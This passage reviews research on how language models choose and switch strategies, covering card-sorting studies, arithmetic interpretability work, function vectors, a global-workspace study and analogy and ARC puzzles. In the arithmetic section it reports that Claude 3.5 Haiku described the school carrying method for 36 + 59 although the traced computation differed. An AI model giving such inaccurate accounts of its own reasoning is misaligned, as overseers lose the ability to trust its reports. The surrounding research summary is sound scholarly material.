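The paper also reports that none of the responses used extended reasoning, and a one-sentence explanation written after an answer can't improve that answer. If it worked through the dates first, a model might conclude that a cowboy who stays from Sunday to Monday needs no explanation. The researchers describe turning extended reasoning off only for Qwen3.5, which kept running out of time, and they left the other models on their default settings. If the default for Gemini 3.1 Pro included some reasoning before the answer, that could help explain why it did so much better.

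Models' tendency to read riddles too cleverly may be part of a wider problem. Fascendini and colleagues compare their results with Tomer Ullman's work on models that interpret images. Ullman showed these models pictures arranged like famous optical illusions, but with the illusion removed. In one picture, two lines that looked different in length really were different, but the models still reported an illusion.

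### Sorting cards when the rule changes

A riddle gives no feedback, so a solver who chooses the wrong approach may never find out. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists have used since the 1940s, people learn after every choice whether they were right.

Suppose four cards on a table show one red circle, two green triangles, three blue crosses and four yellow stars. You have to match a new card, with three green circles, to one of them. It matches the triangles by colour, the red circle by shape and the crosses by number. Nobody tells you which rule applies, only whether each match is right. Once you have found the rule and used it for a while, it changes without warning. Continuing to use the old rule after that is called a perseverative error.

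Three groups of researchers gave this test to language models and reached different conclusions. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that all the models it tested scored well below people. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) found that models could match or slightly outperform people, but only under some conditions. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that four of the five models it tested beat people and the fifth matched them.

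| | de Langis and colleagues | Hao and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, in two sizes each | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The same three, plus o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 |
| Form of the cards | Text | Text or images | Text |
| What the model writes | A number only | The choice alone, or its reasoning as well | A brief reason and the choice |
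| When the rule changes | After 10 to 15 cards | After 10 correct matches in a row | After 8 correct matches in a row |
| Human comparison | Older studies | 30 new participants | 120 new participants |

The models that de Langis and her co-authors tested were right on 27% to 44% of the cards. Someone who picked one of the three rules at random for each card would get about a third right. The researchers estimate from an older study that people get about 77% right. Between 31% and 50% of the models' answers followed the previous rule, and these errors did not become rarer as the models received more feedback on the new rule. All six models became less accurate as the test went on. Larger models were not consistently better, since the larger versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 both did slightly worse than the smaller ones.

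Hao and colleagues counted how many times a model made ten correct matches in a row in 64 cards. The highest average was 5.0. They tested the same models with and without written reasoning, using the same kind of text cards.

| | Choice alone | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 | 5.0 |

The human participants averaged 4.73. A model usually failed to complete a single run when it only named its choice, but did about as well as people when it wrote out what it had observed and which rule it suspected.

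### Why the card-sorting results disagree

Written reasoning probably explains most of the disagreement. Li's models gave a brief reason each time, and the prompt for the next card included all their earlier reasons and results. De Langis's models had to answer with a number alone. Hao's models, which included some of the strongest of 2024, failed in a similar way when they named only their choices, so a difference in model quality isn't needed to explain why de Langis's models failed. But none of the three studies let the six open models write out their reasoning, so they might have failed even then.

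Writing out its reasoning probably helps a model because it can use that text on the next card. A person who has just been told "wrong" can remember that colour has stopped working. A model that writes only numbers has to work out the current rule from the whole history of cards and feedback every time, whereas one that has written "colour has failed, so I'll try shape" can reread that sentence.

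De Langis and colleagues chose to leave out written reasoning. People take about a second per card, and the researchers argue that the test measures automatic rather than deliberate thinking. Leaving out written reasoning is a reasonable way to study what a model can do without intermediate steps. But a person who answers in a second can still use a conclusion reached several cards earlier, so a model that isn't allowed to write its conclusions down isn't clearly in the same position. The restriction also makes this a poor test of whether a model can change strategy in normal use, where it can usually reason in writing at length.

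Some models may also have done well partly because the researchers told them which strategies to consider. Hao's standard instructions said that the rule would use only colour, shape or number, and never a combination. Without the sentence ruling out combinations, Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 2.6 runs instead of 4.8, even with written reasoning. GPT-4o fell from 4.6 to 3.5, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only from 5.0 to 4.7.

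One of the three examples in the instructions that de Langis and her co-authors published is wrong. It is supposed to show matching by number, but it pairs two yellow triangles with four green triangles, which is a match by shape. Only one of the three published versions of the instructions warns that the rule may change. If the models received these instructions as printed, the test was harder than it should have been. Hao's results suggest that the models would probably have struggled anyway, because the stronger models failed under clearer instructions when they couldn't write out their reasoning.

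Showing the cards as images lowered some scores. With written reasoning, GPT-4o averaged 4.6 runs on text but 2.5 on images, and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 4.8 on text but 2.9 on images. Both sometimes misread the pictures, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified every feature correctly and averaged 4.8 on images. A model that misreads a card may drop a correct rule because the feedback seems to contradict it. Misreading can't explain de Langis's results, because those models had only text.

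Hao and colleagues also turned the cards into alien planetary systems, with types of orbit instead of shapes, atmospheres instead of colours and moons instead of the number of symbols. Models again failed when they named only their choice and did well when they reasoned in writing. The new story makes it less likely that they did well by reciting remembered answers, but they may still have recognised the familiar pattern of a hidden rule that changes.

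More reasoning doesn't always help. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, was the only one of Li's five models that did not beat people, while GPT-4o beat them after writing only a brief reason. The best scores came from Gemini 1.5 Pro and from o4-mini, which was also trained to reason at length. The models in all three studies date from 2024 and early 2025, and companies have since replaced them with stronger ones.

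### What perseverative errors measure

Even perfect players make perseverative errors, because they can't know the rule has changed until they use the old one and get a card wrong. Two rules then remain, and they choose the wrong one half the time. If every card distinguishes between the three rules, a perfect player averages one perseverative error and half an error of another kind for each rule change.

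With text cards and written reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 6.3 perseverative errors on average, slightly fewer than the 6.9 that people made. It completed five runs and so met five rule changes, which made about five of its errors unavoidable, so neither people nor the model had much trouble giving up an old rule.

It also offers a simpler explanation for why most models tested by Li and his co-authors made more perseverative errors than other errors, while people did the opposite. Even a perfect player makes more perseverative errors than other errors after each change, so the models may simply have made fewer careless mistakes than the participants, who were students doing 64 rounds of the same task. The researchers instead take such differences as evidence that models decide differently from people.

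A low count of perseverative errors can be just as misleading. When Hao's models saw images and named only their choice, they averaged 1.7 to 6.2 such errors. They rarely found a rule, so they had little opportunity to persist with an old one. Perseverative errors are therefore informative only alongside the number of rules a model has found and the number of rule changes it has faced.

### Ignoring misleading information

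People sometimes have to suppress a response prompted by their surroundings, even when they know the right rule. De Langis and colleagues tested models on this with the flanker task. The model has to answer "A" if the middle letter of a string is X or C, and "L" if it is B or V. In "XXCXX", every letter maps to "A". In "BBCBB", the middle letter maps to "A" but the letters around it map to "L".

The models were almost perfect on the first kind of string, but only about 40% to 60% correct on the second. People usually get 93% to 96% of such strings right, although they respond more slowly than when all the letters agree. The models may have been unable to ignore the surrounding letters, or they may have had trouble finding the middle one. The experiment doesn't show which, so it is weak evidence that models choose the wrong response when they know the right rule. As in the card test, the models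 couldn't write anything before answering.

The same group also varied the wording and punctuation of the prompts in their five psychological tests. For one pair of small models, when one model led by at least ten percentage points on a test with one version of the prompt, the other led by at least that much with another version about 16% of the time. A single prompt is therefore a poor basis for deciding which of two models is more flexible.

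### When changing strategy doesn't pay

Flexibility can also be a mistake. Li and colleagues gave their five models and another 120 people a gambling task with ten boxes, some red and some blue. In each round, players guessed the colour of the box that held a gold coin and bet 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of their points. They could see how many boxes were of each colour, so they knew the odds.

People bet cautiously when six boxes were one colour and four were the other, and much more when the split was nine to one. The models adjusted their bets much less. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet about 90% of their points whatever the odds, and they earned the highest scores of all. Gemini 1.5 Pro raised its bets noticeably when the odds were good, but it scored below people because it bet so little overall.

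Players earn the highest average score by always betting as much as they can, which explains this result. With 100 points and a 60% chance of winning, a bet of 95 leaves either 195 or 5 points, an average of 119, while a bet of 25 leaves 125 or 75, an average of 105. Someone who wanted steady growth over many rounds would bet about 20% of their points at these odds and 80% when nine of the ten boxes were the same colour, which is closer to what people did.

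Li and colleagues call the models' betting rigid, and note that people who similarly don't adjust their bets are more likely to have certain psychiatric conditions. But the instructions asked players to maximise their points, and two of the models had a good strategy for doing that, so they had no reason to change it. To show that a model chooses its strategy badly, researchers need a task where changing strategy would improve the result.

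### Checking pairs or eliminating them

In the card test, a model has to discover the rule. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) instead told models the rule and let them choose how to apply it. Their task resembles finding which two switches control a lamp. The model is told how the two switches combine, for example that the lamp lights only when both are on, and sees a record of which switches were on and whether the lamp was lit.

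A solver can check one pair of switches at a time against the whole record, or it can go through the record line by line and eliminate every pair that doesn't fit. Checking pairs requires little memory, because the solver only has to keep one pair in mind. Elimination can be quicker, but the solver has to keep track of every pair that is still possible.

The number of pairs to check rises from three with three switches to 120 with 16, the largest number in the experiment. The researchers created 3,000 problems that varied in the number of switches, the length of the record and the way of combining two switches. They used these to test two models trained for extended reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Next Thinking, and two related models without that training, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next Instruct.

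All four models mostly checked pairs when there were few switches, and used elimination more often as the number grew. Nobody had told them to switch methods or, the researchers argue, rewarded them for saving effort. The change doesn't seem to depend on training for extended reasoning, because the models without that training behaved similarly.

The models used elimination less when the lamp lit only if exactly one of the two switches was on, or only if both were in the same position. DeepSeek's models still moved towards elimination on these problems, but Qwen's kept checking pairs almost every time. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that elimination helps little in such cases, because a single line of the record doesn't rule out pairs quickly enough to justify the memory elimination requires.

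This explanation seems only partly right. Suppose, for example, that eight of the 16 switches are on and each of the 120 pairs is equally likely to be correct.

| The lamp lights when | Pairs left if it is lit | Pairs left if it is dark | Average number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both switches are on | 28 | 92 | 77 |
| Exactly one switch is on | 64 | 56 | 60 |

On average, one line of the record eliminates more pairs under the "exactly one" rule than under the "both" rule. But under the "both" rule, a lit lamp lets the solver cross out all eight switches that were off. Under the "exactly one" rule, every switch still belongs to some possible pair, so the solver has to keep track of pairs instead of switches. The models may have avoided elimination because the remaining pairs were hard to track, even though it would have ruled out many pairs.

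The researchers then tried to predict which method a model would use from the number of possible pairs and the length of the record. More pairs made elimination more likely. For a typical number of pairs, each extra line in the record reduced the odds of elimination by about 14%. But the fit was weak, with a pseudo R² of 0.16, where 0 means the predictors don't help. The number of pairs alone gave 0.147, so the length of the record added very little. The poor fit may be partly because the calculation left out how the switches combined, which clearly affected the choice. On average, the models' choice of method changed with the size of the problem, but size was a poor predictor of their choice on any one problem.

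Another language model, Kimi-K2, classified the method each model had used from its written reasoning. It agreed with human labels on 86 of 100 test cases, so about one label in seven may be wrong. Random errors would make the real pattern look weaker than it is. But if Kimi-K2 was more likely to label long answers as elimination, it could have created some of the pattern, because answers became longer as the number of switches grew.

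Extended reasoning affected accuracy more clearly than it affected the choice of method. DeepSeek-R1 remained almost perfect on every rule, while DeepSeek-V3 did worse on the "exactly one" and "same position" rules as the number of switches grew. When V3 had to answer without written steps, its accuracy soon fell close to chance or zero. Two models can therefore choose similar methods as a problem gets harder but differ in how well they carry them out.

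Hu and colleagues see the change of method as evidence that models balance results against effort, as people do in rational metareasoning. To support this, they would need to show that elimination saved effort or produced better answers on the problems where models chose it. They report accuracy and length for different kinds of problem, but don't compare the two methods on the same problems. A model might also use elimination on large problems because its training examples did, rather than to balance results against effort.

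The experiments also had no human participants. People might start using elimination on problems with fewer switches than the models did, because checking dozens of pairs by hand is tedious. Or they might start only on problems with more switches, because they find it hard to remember which pairs remain. Giving people the same problems with a pencil and paper would show at how many switches they change methods, and whether they, like the models, avoid elimination under the "exactly one" rule.

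## What is found inside language models

Hu and colleagues identified a model's method from its written reasoning, which may not match the computation that produced its answer. Researchers can also look for the method in the model's internal activity. They have done this most thoroughly for arithmetic, because a short sum has one right answer and several possible methods.

### How researchers trace a computation

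A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds information to a long list of numbers that represents the token. A layer consists mainly of attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's, and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), which are groups of neurons that compute new information at each position. After the last layer, the model uses the numbers at the final position to score every possible next token.

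Researchers find out which parts of a model a task depends on by changing a part and seeing whether the answer changes. Suppose a model correctly completes "226 − 68 =" with 158. The researchers run it on a different problem, "21 + 17 =", and record the activity of every part. They then run the subtraction again, but replace one part's activity with its recording from the addition. If the model still gives 158 a high probability, the answer depends little on that part. If 158 becomes less likely and 38 more likely, the answer depends on that part. After testing every part this way, they have a circuit, a small set of parts that accounts for most of the model's performance on the task.

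Researchers can know that a part of a model matters without knowing what it does. To find out, they have to guess at a rule and check how well it predicts the part's activity, and they may only think of rules that make sense to people.

### Rough rules that add up to an exact answer

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced how four models add, subtract, multiply and divide: two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The models read each number as a single token and had to answer with a single token, so they couldn't write out any steps.

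In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLPs in the second half of the network computed the answer, mostly using about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each layer. The researchers plotted each neuron's activity on a grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. Many grids showed simple patterns. One neuron was active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of those answers. Others responded to even numbers, to answers that leave a certain remainder when divided by a particular number, or to two identical numbers.

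The researchers then wrote a program to sort the neurons. For each rule, it listed the problems the rule should cover and compared that list with an equally long list of the problems where a neuron contributed most. If the lists overlapped by at least 60%, the neuron counted as following the rule. The program matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. This high match rate was easier to reach because the program tried many ranges and remainders on every neuron, and a neuron could match a rule while missing up to 40% of its cases.

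The researchers call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics". To see how rough rules can produce an exact answer, suppose four of them each add one point to every answer they fit. The range from 150 to 180 comes from the real neuron, and the other three rules are invented examples of the same kinds.

| Possible answer to 226 − 68 | 150 to 180 | 130 to 160 | Even | Remainder of 3 after dividing by 5 | Points |
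|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 153 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

No single rule comes close to identifying the answer, since 31 whole numbers lie between 150 and 180. But only 158 fits all four. Without the rule for even numbers, 153 would fit as well as 158, though the model might still get the answer right if it had other rules to separate them.

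The real circuits behaved much like this. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it usually fell less on other problems. They also tried switching off the neurons whose rules applied to a given problem. In Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, while removing randomly chosen important neurons did much less damage. This is better evidence than the 91%, because it shows that the researchers could use the rules to predict which neurons each problem needed.

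The models' mistakes do not seem to come from having too few rules. In a sample of 100 problems, Llama had more matching neurons on average on the problems it got wrong than on those it got right, but together those neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly less.

"Heuristic" is a slightly misleading name for some of these neurons. A neuron that responds only to answers between 150 and 180 has to use both numbers, so it is already doing a rough subtraction.

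### Two paths through 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Single neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute network to imitate the model's MLPs with 30 million "features". These are easier to interpret because each is rarely active and often stands for one recognisable thing. The researchers traced how the features influenced each other, then tested their conclusions by changing the corresponding activity in the real model.

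The model used two paths in parallel. One estimated that the answer was near 92. The other worked out that the answer ended in 5, because one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Together they gave 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can therefore be wrong by a few units without changing the answer, although an estimate of 89 would have given 85.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. This explanation did not match the computation they had traced, which is a reason to be cautious about classifying a model's method from its own account. Hu's models, however, wrote their steps before answering, so those steps could at least affect the answer.

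The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't mention addition. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 was likely to end at minute 45.

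The model had therefore learned a small piece of arithmetic that it could use in very different contexts. It also had to recognise that a citation required addition, and Lindsey and co-authors don't know how it did so. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

### Adding with clock hands

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, models add by a single algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number *a* by combining its size with its position on several circles:

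a, cos(2πa ÷ T) and sin(2πa ÷ T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each circle works like a clock with T hours. To add two numbers, the model in effect adds the angles of their clock hands. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Hours on the clock | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less any full turns | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
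| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 |

The other clocks help because the hours on the 100-hour clock are only 3.6 degrees apart. An error of 11 degrees would move the answer by about three hours on that clock, but by less than a third of an hour on the 10-hour clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem in a small network trained on clock arithmetic. A single circle gives high scores to the right answer's neighbours as well as to the right answer, so the network uses several circles at once.

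To test whether GPT-J uses these clocks, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then restored only the part of the original number's representation that their formula describes. This was about 86% as effective at recovering the right answer as restoring the whole representation. They also found that attention heads first bring the two numbers together, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then form the clocks for the sum, and later MLPs turn these into an answer.

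The researchers couldn't isolate the step that combines the angles, and they say the clock method may be one of several that the models use. The evidence was weaker for Llama 3.1, although that model was the most accurate of the three. The formula also captured less of what GPT-J uses for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

### Do the accounts conflict?

Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but one concluded that the models use no robust algorithm and the other that they use an elegant one. Most of this disagreement arises because one group looked at single neurons and the other at patterns across many neurons. A neuron that reads the 5-hour clock will be active for every answer with a certain remainder, so Nikankin's program will label it as a remainder rule, while a neuron that reads the 100-hour clock will look like a rule about a range of answers. Claude's two paths are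 also consistent with this explanation, since one gave the rough size of the answer and the other its last digit.

Later work gives some support to combining the accounts. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a Llama model answers questions such as what time it is four hours after 18:00. Six of its neurons together produce roughly the right angle on the 5-hour clock. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests, from a small, preliminary analysis, that the supposed heuristics may be fragments of circuits that each handle one digit.

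These models most likely add by a fairly general method, using many imprecise neurons. Nikankin and colleagues would probably object that clocks are only part of the mechanism, and the clock formula does leave some of the neurons' activity unexplained. All three groups also studied short sums, and neither a rule about answers from 150 to 180 nor a 100-hour clock can add two ten-digit numbers on its own.

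### What selects a method

Every rule that applies to a given sum adds to the scores, so these circuits do not need to select one. This is closer to the weighted-additive strategy than to take-the-best, in which a person stops at the first cue that decides the matter. A bag of heuristics therefore differs from the adaptive toolbox that Gigerenzer and his colleagues attribute to people. The rules in the bag are more like cues that all contribute to a single decision than like strategies a person could choose between.

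A language model doing arithmetic has to select an operation. Nikankin and colleagues found that different operations shared only about half of their important neurons, so the model uses partly different neurons when a plus is changed to a minus. Lindsey and colleagues found a subtler example of selection in (4 + 5) × 3. The features for 4 + 5 normally push the model to answer 9, but other features, which responded to the type of expression, made it use 9 as a step towards 27.

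Models also have internal signals for whole tasks, which Eric Todd and colleagues called function vectors in a 2023 paper. They gave models pairs of words such as opposites, recorded the output of a few attention heads, and averaged it over many prompts. When they added this average to a model's activity as it processed a new word, with no examples in the prompt, the model often produced that word's opposite. The average therefore represented the task of finding opposites rather than any particular pair. They could also add and subtract some function vectors to specify a new combination of tasks, much as with the task inputs in Yang's small network.

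Function vectors show how a model can represent a task it has recognised. But a list of opposites makes the task fairly obvious, while the hot cake problem includes no cue to think about what mittens do. A signal for "consider what the object does" would be much better evidence of strategy selection, especially if it appeared only in problems where association fails.

### Recalled facts against the prompt

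A prompt sometimes contradicts what a model learned in training, and the model can answer from either. Qinan Yu, Jack Merullo and Ellie Pavlick (2023) studied this by telling models, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, then asking for the capital. They found some attention heads that promoted the answer learned in training and others that promoted the one in the prompt. By changing the strength of a single head, they could make a model give the prompt's answer up to 88% of the time.

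The choice also depended on how often the country and the false capital had appeared in the training data. Frequency can be a sensible guide to whether a fact is reliable, but not to whether the user wants the real capital or is describing a fictional world. A similar competition might contribute to models' errors on altered riddles, where remembering the original answer made them slightly less likely to solve the altered version, but nobody has traced those errors to particular attention heads.

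### Do experts specialise by topic?

In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer contains several alternative groups of neurons, called experts, and a small component called a router, whose only function is to pick a few experts for each token. This saves computation because the other experts are not used. The name "expert" suggests that one might handle chemistry and another law.

Albert Jiang and colleagues at Mistral AI looked for specialisation by topic in Mixtral, a model from December 2023 with eight experts per layer and a router that picks two of them for each token. They found no obvious difference between the experts used for biology and philosophy papers, and only a slight one for mathematics. The router's choices seemed to depend more on the form of the text, such as the indentation in code. OLMoE, released in 2024 by the Allen Institute for AI, has 64 smaller experts per layer,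 and its developers did find some that specialised in subjects or types of text.

Even if experts were clearly specialised, routing tokens to them would not amount to choosing a strategy. Mixtral's routers select experts for each token at each of its 32 layers, which makes 3,200 selections for 100 tokens. The model could use different experts for two solutions that follow the same method, or mostly the same experts for solutions that follow different methods. To link routing to strategies, researchers would have to show that the experts change with the method even when the topic and wording stay the same.

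### A shared workspace

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) provides the closest thing to a direct view of a model selecting a strategy. According to global workspace theory, which comes from neuroscience, the brain does most of its processing in separate specialised systems but makes a small amount of information available to all of them, and people can report and reason with this information.

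The researchers looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of internal activity that, on average over a thousand prompts, made the model more likely to say that word immediately or later. They could then see which patterns were active at any point, or swap one for another. Typically about 25 were active at once in the middle layers, and together they accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity.

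Researchers gave a model a history of choices between A and B that ended with A. They told it that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. After a happy outcome, signals for words such as "repeat" were active inside the model and it chose A. After a sad one, the signal for "switch" was active and it chose B. When the researchers swapped these signals, the choices reversed, so the signals helped determine the choice.

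This resembles the decision people face in the card-sorting test after hearing that a match was wrong. But the prompt named both strategies and told the model to consider them, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would have considered switching without those instructions.

Another experiment tested whether different tasks use the same signal. Replacing the model's internal signal for "France" with the one for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The experiment included similar swaps for countries, months, animals and numbers across sixteen tasks. The swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised this to 101. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the method may fail to find the right signals for them.

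Not every task depended on the workspace. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The model evidently had the information about the language in more than one form, and used the workspace only for less routine tasks.

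The researchers also suppressed the ten most active words across a range of layers, except those the model was about to output. The model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but it became much worse at questions that needed an unstated intermediate step. For example, to answer "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", a model must first identify the animal as a spider. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps. This may help explain why models did so much better at card sorting with written reasoning, since a written conclusion doesn't have to stay in the workspace.

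Gurnee and colleagues don't know what causes information to enter the workspace. They have found where a model can hold the decision to repeat or switch, and shown that this decision affects what the model does next, but they haven't shown how the model reaches it. Most of their evidence comes from Anthropic's models, whose internals outsiders can't inspect, though *J-Space* reports reproducing a small example on an open model. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of exchanges with one of the researchers, which led to some further experiments.

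The altered riddles would be a good next test. If an internal signal for "riddle" or "trick" were active when a model wrongly looked for a catch, researchers could suppress that signal and see whether the model gave the plain answer. If it did, the model could already solve the problem and had only chosen the wrong approach.

### Do many heuristics prevent generalisation?

Nikankin and colleagues contrast the bag of heuristics they describe with a robust algorithm, and suggest that models may need fundamental changes to become better at mathematics. But a system made of heuristics could still generalise. The toolbox account attributes people's flexibility to their many heuristics, so having many heuristics doesn't by itself make a model less flexible than a person.

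The number of new cases the rules cover matters more. There are 90,601 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 300, and Nikankin's circuit for addition has 3,200 important neurons in its later layers. Many of these neurons must therefore help with a large number of sums. A rule about even answers applies to a sum whether or not it appeared in training. The feature for adding 6 and 9 shows that a narrow rule can also help in very different contexts.

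The rules limit how far a model can generalise. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with answers around 15,000, and neither do new combinations of such neurons. Someone who knows how to carry can add fifty-digit numbers, but usually needs pencil and paper, and even then relies on a memorised table of single-digit sums, applied one column at a time. A model that writes out its steps could do the same, so its performance without written steps should be compared with mental arithmetic rather than arithmetic on paper.

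## Puzzles and games that are new to both people and models

Language models are trained on many arithmetic problems, so arithmetic can show how they compute but not how they handle tasks that were not in their training. To test that, researchers need puzzles that are as unfamiliar to the models as to the people they are compared with. Some of the simplest are analogies, in which the solver has to find what changed in one case and make the same change in another.

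### The same puzzle in three alphabets

If "a b" changes to "a c", most people say "g h" should change to "g i", because the second letter moves one place along the alphabet. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues gave five puzzles of this kind to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models from 2024. They then gave everyone the same five puzzles in Greek letters and in an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols, which included the sequence @ % ! ^ #. In that alphabet, if "@ %" changes to "@ !", then "! ^" should change to "! #". The researchers provided each alphabet in order, so nobody needed to know it beforehand.

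| Share correct | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

People did about equally well in all three alphabets. GPT-4o nearly matched the adults on ordinary letters, but on symbols it did worse than the children.

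The models made errors partly because they had trouble counting along an unfamiliar list. They could repeat a symbol when a puzzle called for it, but often failed to move two places forward or one place back. This doesn't explain all their errors, though. When Stevenson and colleagues asked which symbol came before or after another, Claude 3.5 answered about equally well in every alphabet, but it did worse when it had to work out from an example that it needed the neighbouring symbol.

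The models had to answer in at most ten tokens, which left no room to write out steps. Models did far better at card sorting when they could reason in writing, so a higher limit might have improved their scores here too. The scores also depend on what counts as correct. Someone who changes "g h" to "g c" has followed a consistent rule, "replace the last letter with c", but people rarely choose that rule.

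The models' scores for symbols may also be slightly too low. The list of symbols printed in the paper doesn't match the answers to three of the five puzzles. This is probably a misprint, since adults got 89% right, but the models would have lost marks unfairly if they received the misprinted list. This problem doesn't affect the fall in scores from ordinary letters to Greek, which was large for GPT-4o and Gemma.

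### When several analogies compete

In Gick and Holyoak's radiation experiments, people read a single story that contained the solution. Outside the laboratory, people may recall several past cases, some of them misleading. Kodak's managers successfully borrowed Gillette's idea of selling razors cheaply and making money on the blades, but later went wrong by treating digital images as another kind of film.

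Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam (2026), in *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, use Kodak as an example of this problem. They tested 199 people and eight language models with two source stories and two business problems, and solvers had to match each problem with the right story. Some trials included a hint that an analogy might help, but the hint didn't identify the story. The journal accepted the paper in September 2025, so its models are from 2025 or earlier.

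With the hint, models trained for extended reasoning solved 60% to 80% of the problems, while people solved 10% to 30%. The researchers also measured recall, the share of true matches that solvers found, and precision, the share of solvers' matches that were true.

| With a hint | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| Language models | often close to 1 | close to people's for the reasoning models |

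Without a hint, the models generally had lower precision than people. Sen and colleagues therefore recommend that models suggest analogies and people judge whether they fit. But the evidence that people judge better comes mostly from trials without a hint, and anyone using a model can easily tell it to look for an analogy.

Solvers with similar precision can also differ widely in how many mistakes they make. If 30 out of 100 people use the right story and ten use the wrong one, their precision is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. If a model uses the right story in all of its 100 runs but also uses the wrong one in 40, its precision is 100 ÷ 140, or 71%, yet it has misapplied a story four times as often. For a manager, a convincing but wrong analogy may do more harm than a missed one.

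### Grid puzzles

The best-known puzzles meant to be new to both people and models are Chollet's, which he designed to fit his definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. The ARC Prize foundation now runs three versions of the test. The first two, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, use coloured grids. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), each puzzle usually has two to six pairs of grids, and each pair shows a grid before and after the same rule is applied. The solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule.

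In a simple puzzle, the first example might start with a grid containing a blue square of four cells, a red bar of three and a single green cell, and end with only the blue square. The rule could be to keep whatever is blue, to keep squares or to keep the largest shape. In the second example, a red line of five cells stays and two blue cells disappear, so only "keep the largest shape" still fits. The test grid has a blue square of four cells and a yellow L of six, and the right answer keeps the L. A solver who copied the first example would keep the blue square.

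ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format with harder rules, though people can solve its puzzles without training. Leading general-purpose models reportedly scored 3.0% on it in May 2025 and 92.5% in July 2026. Smaller systems with tight limits on computing did less well. ARC Prize reports that 1,455 teams entered its 2025 competition and that the best scored 24%, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle.

### Games without instructions

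The third test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaces the grid puzzles with games. Unlike the earlier puzzles, which supplied all the information, the games require the player to find it, including what the controls do and how to win.

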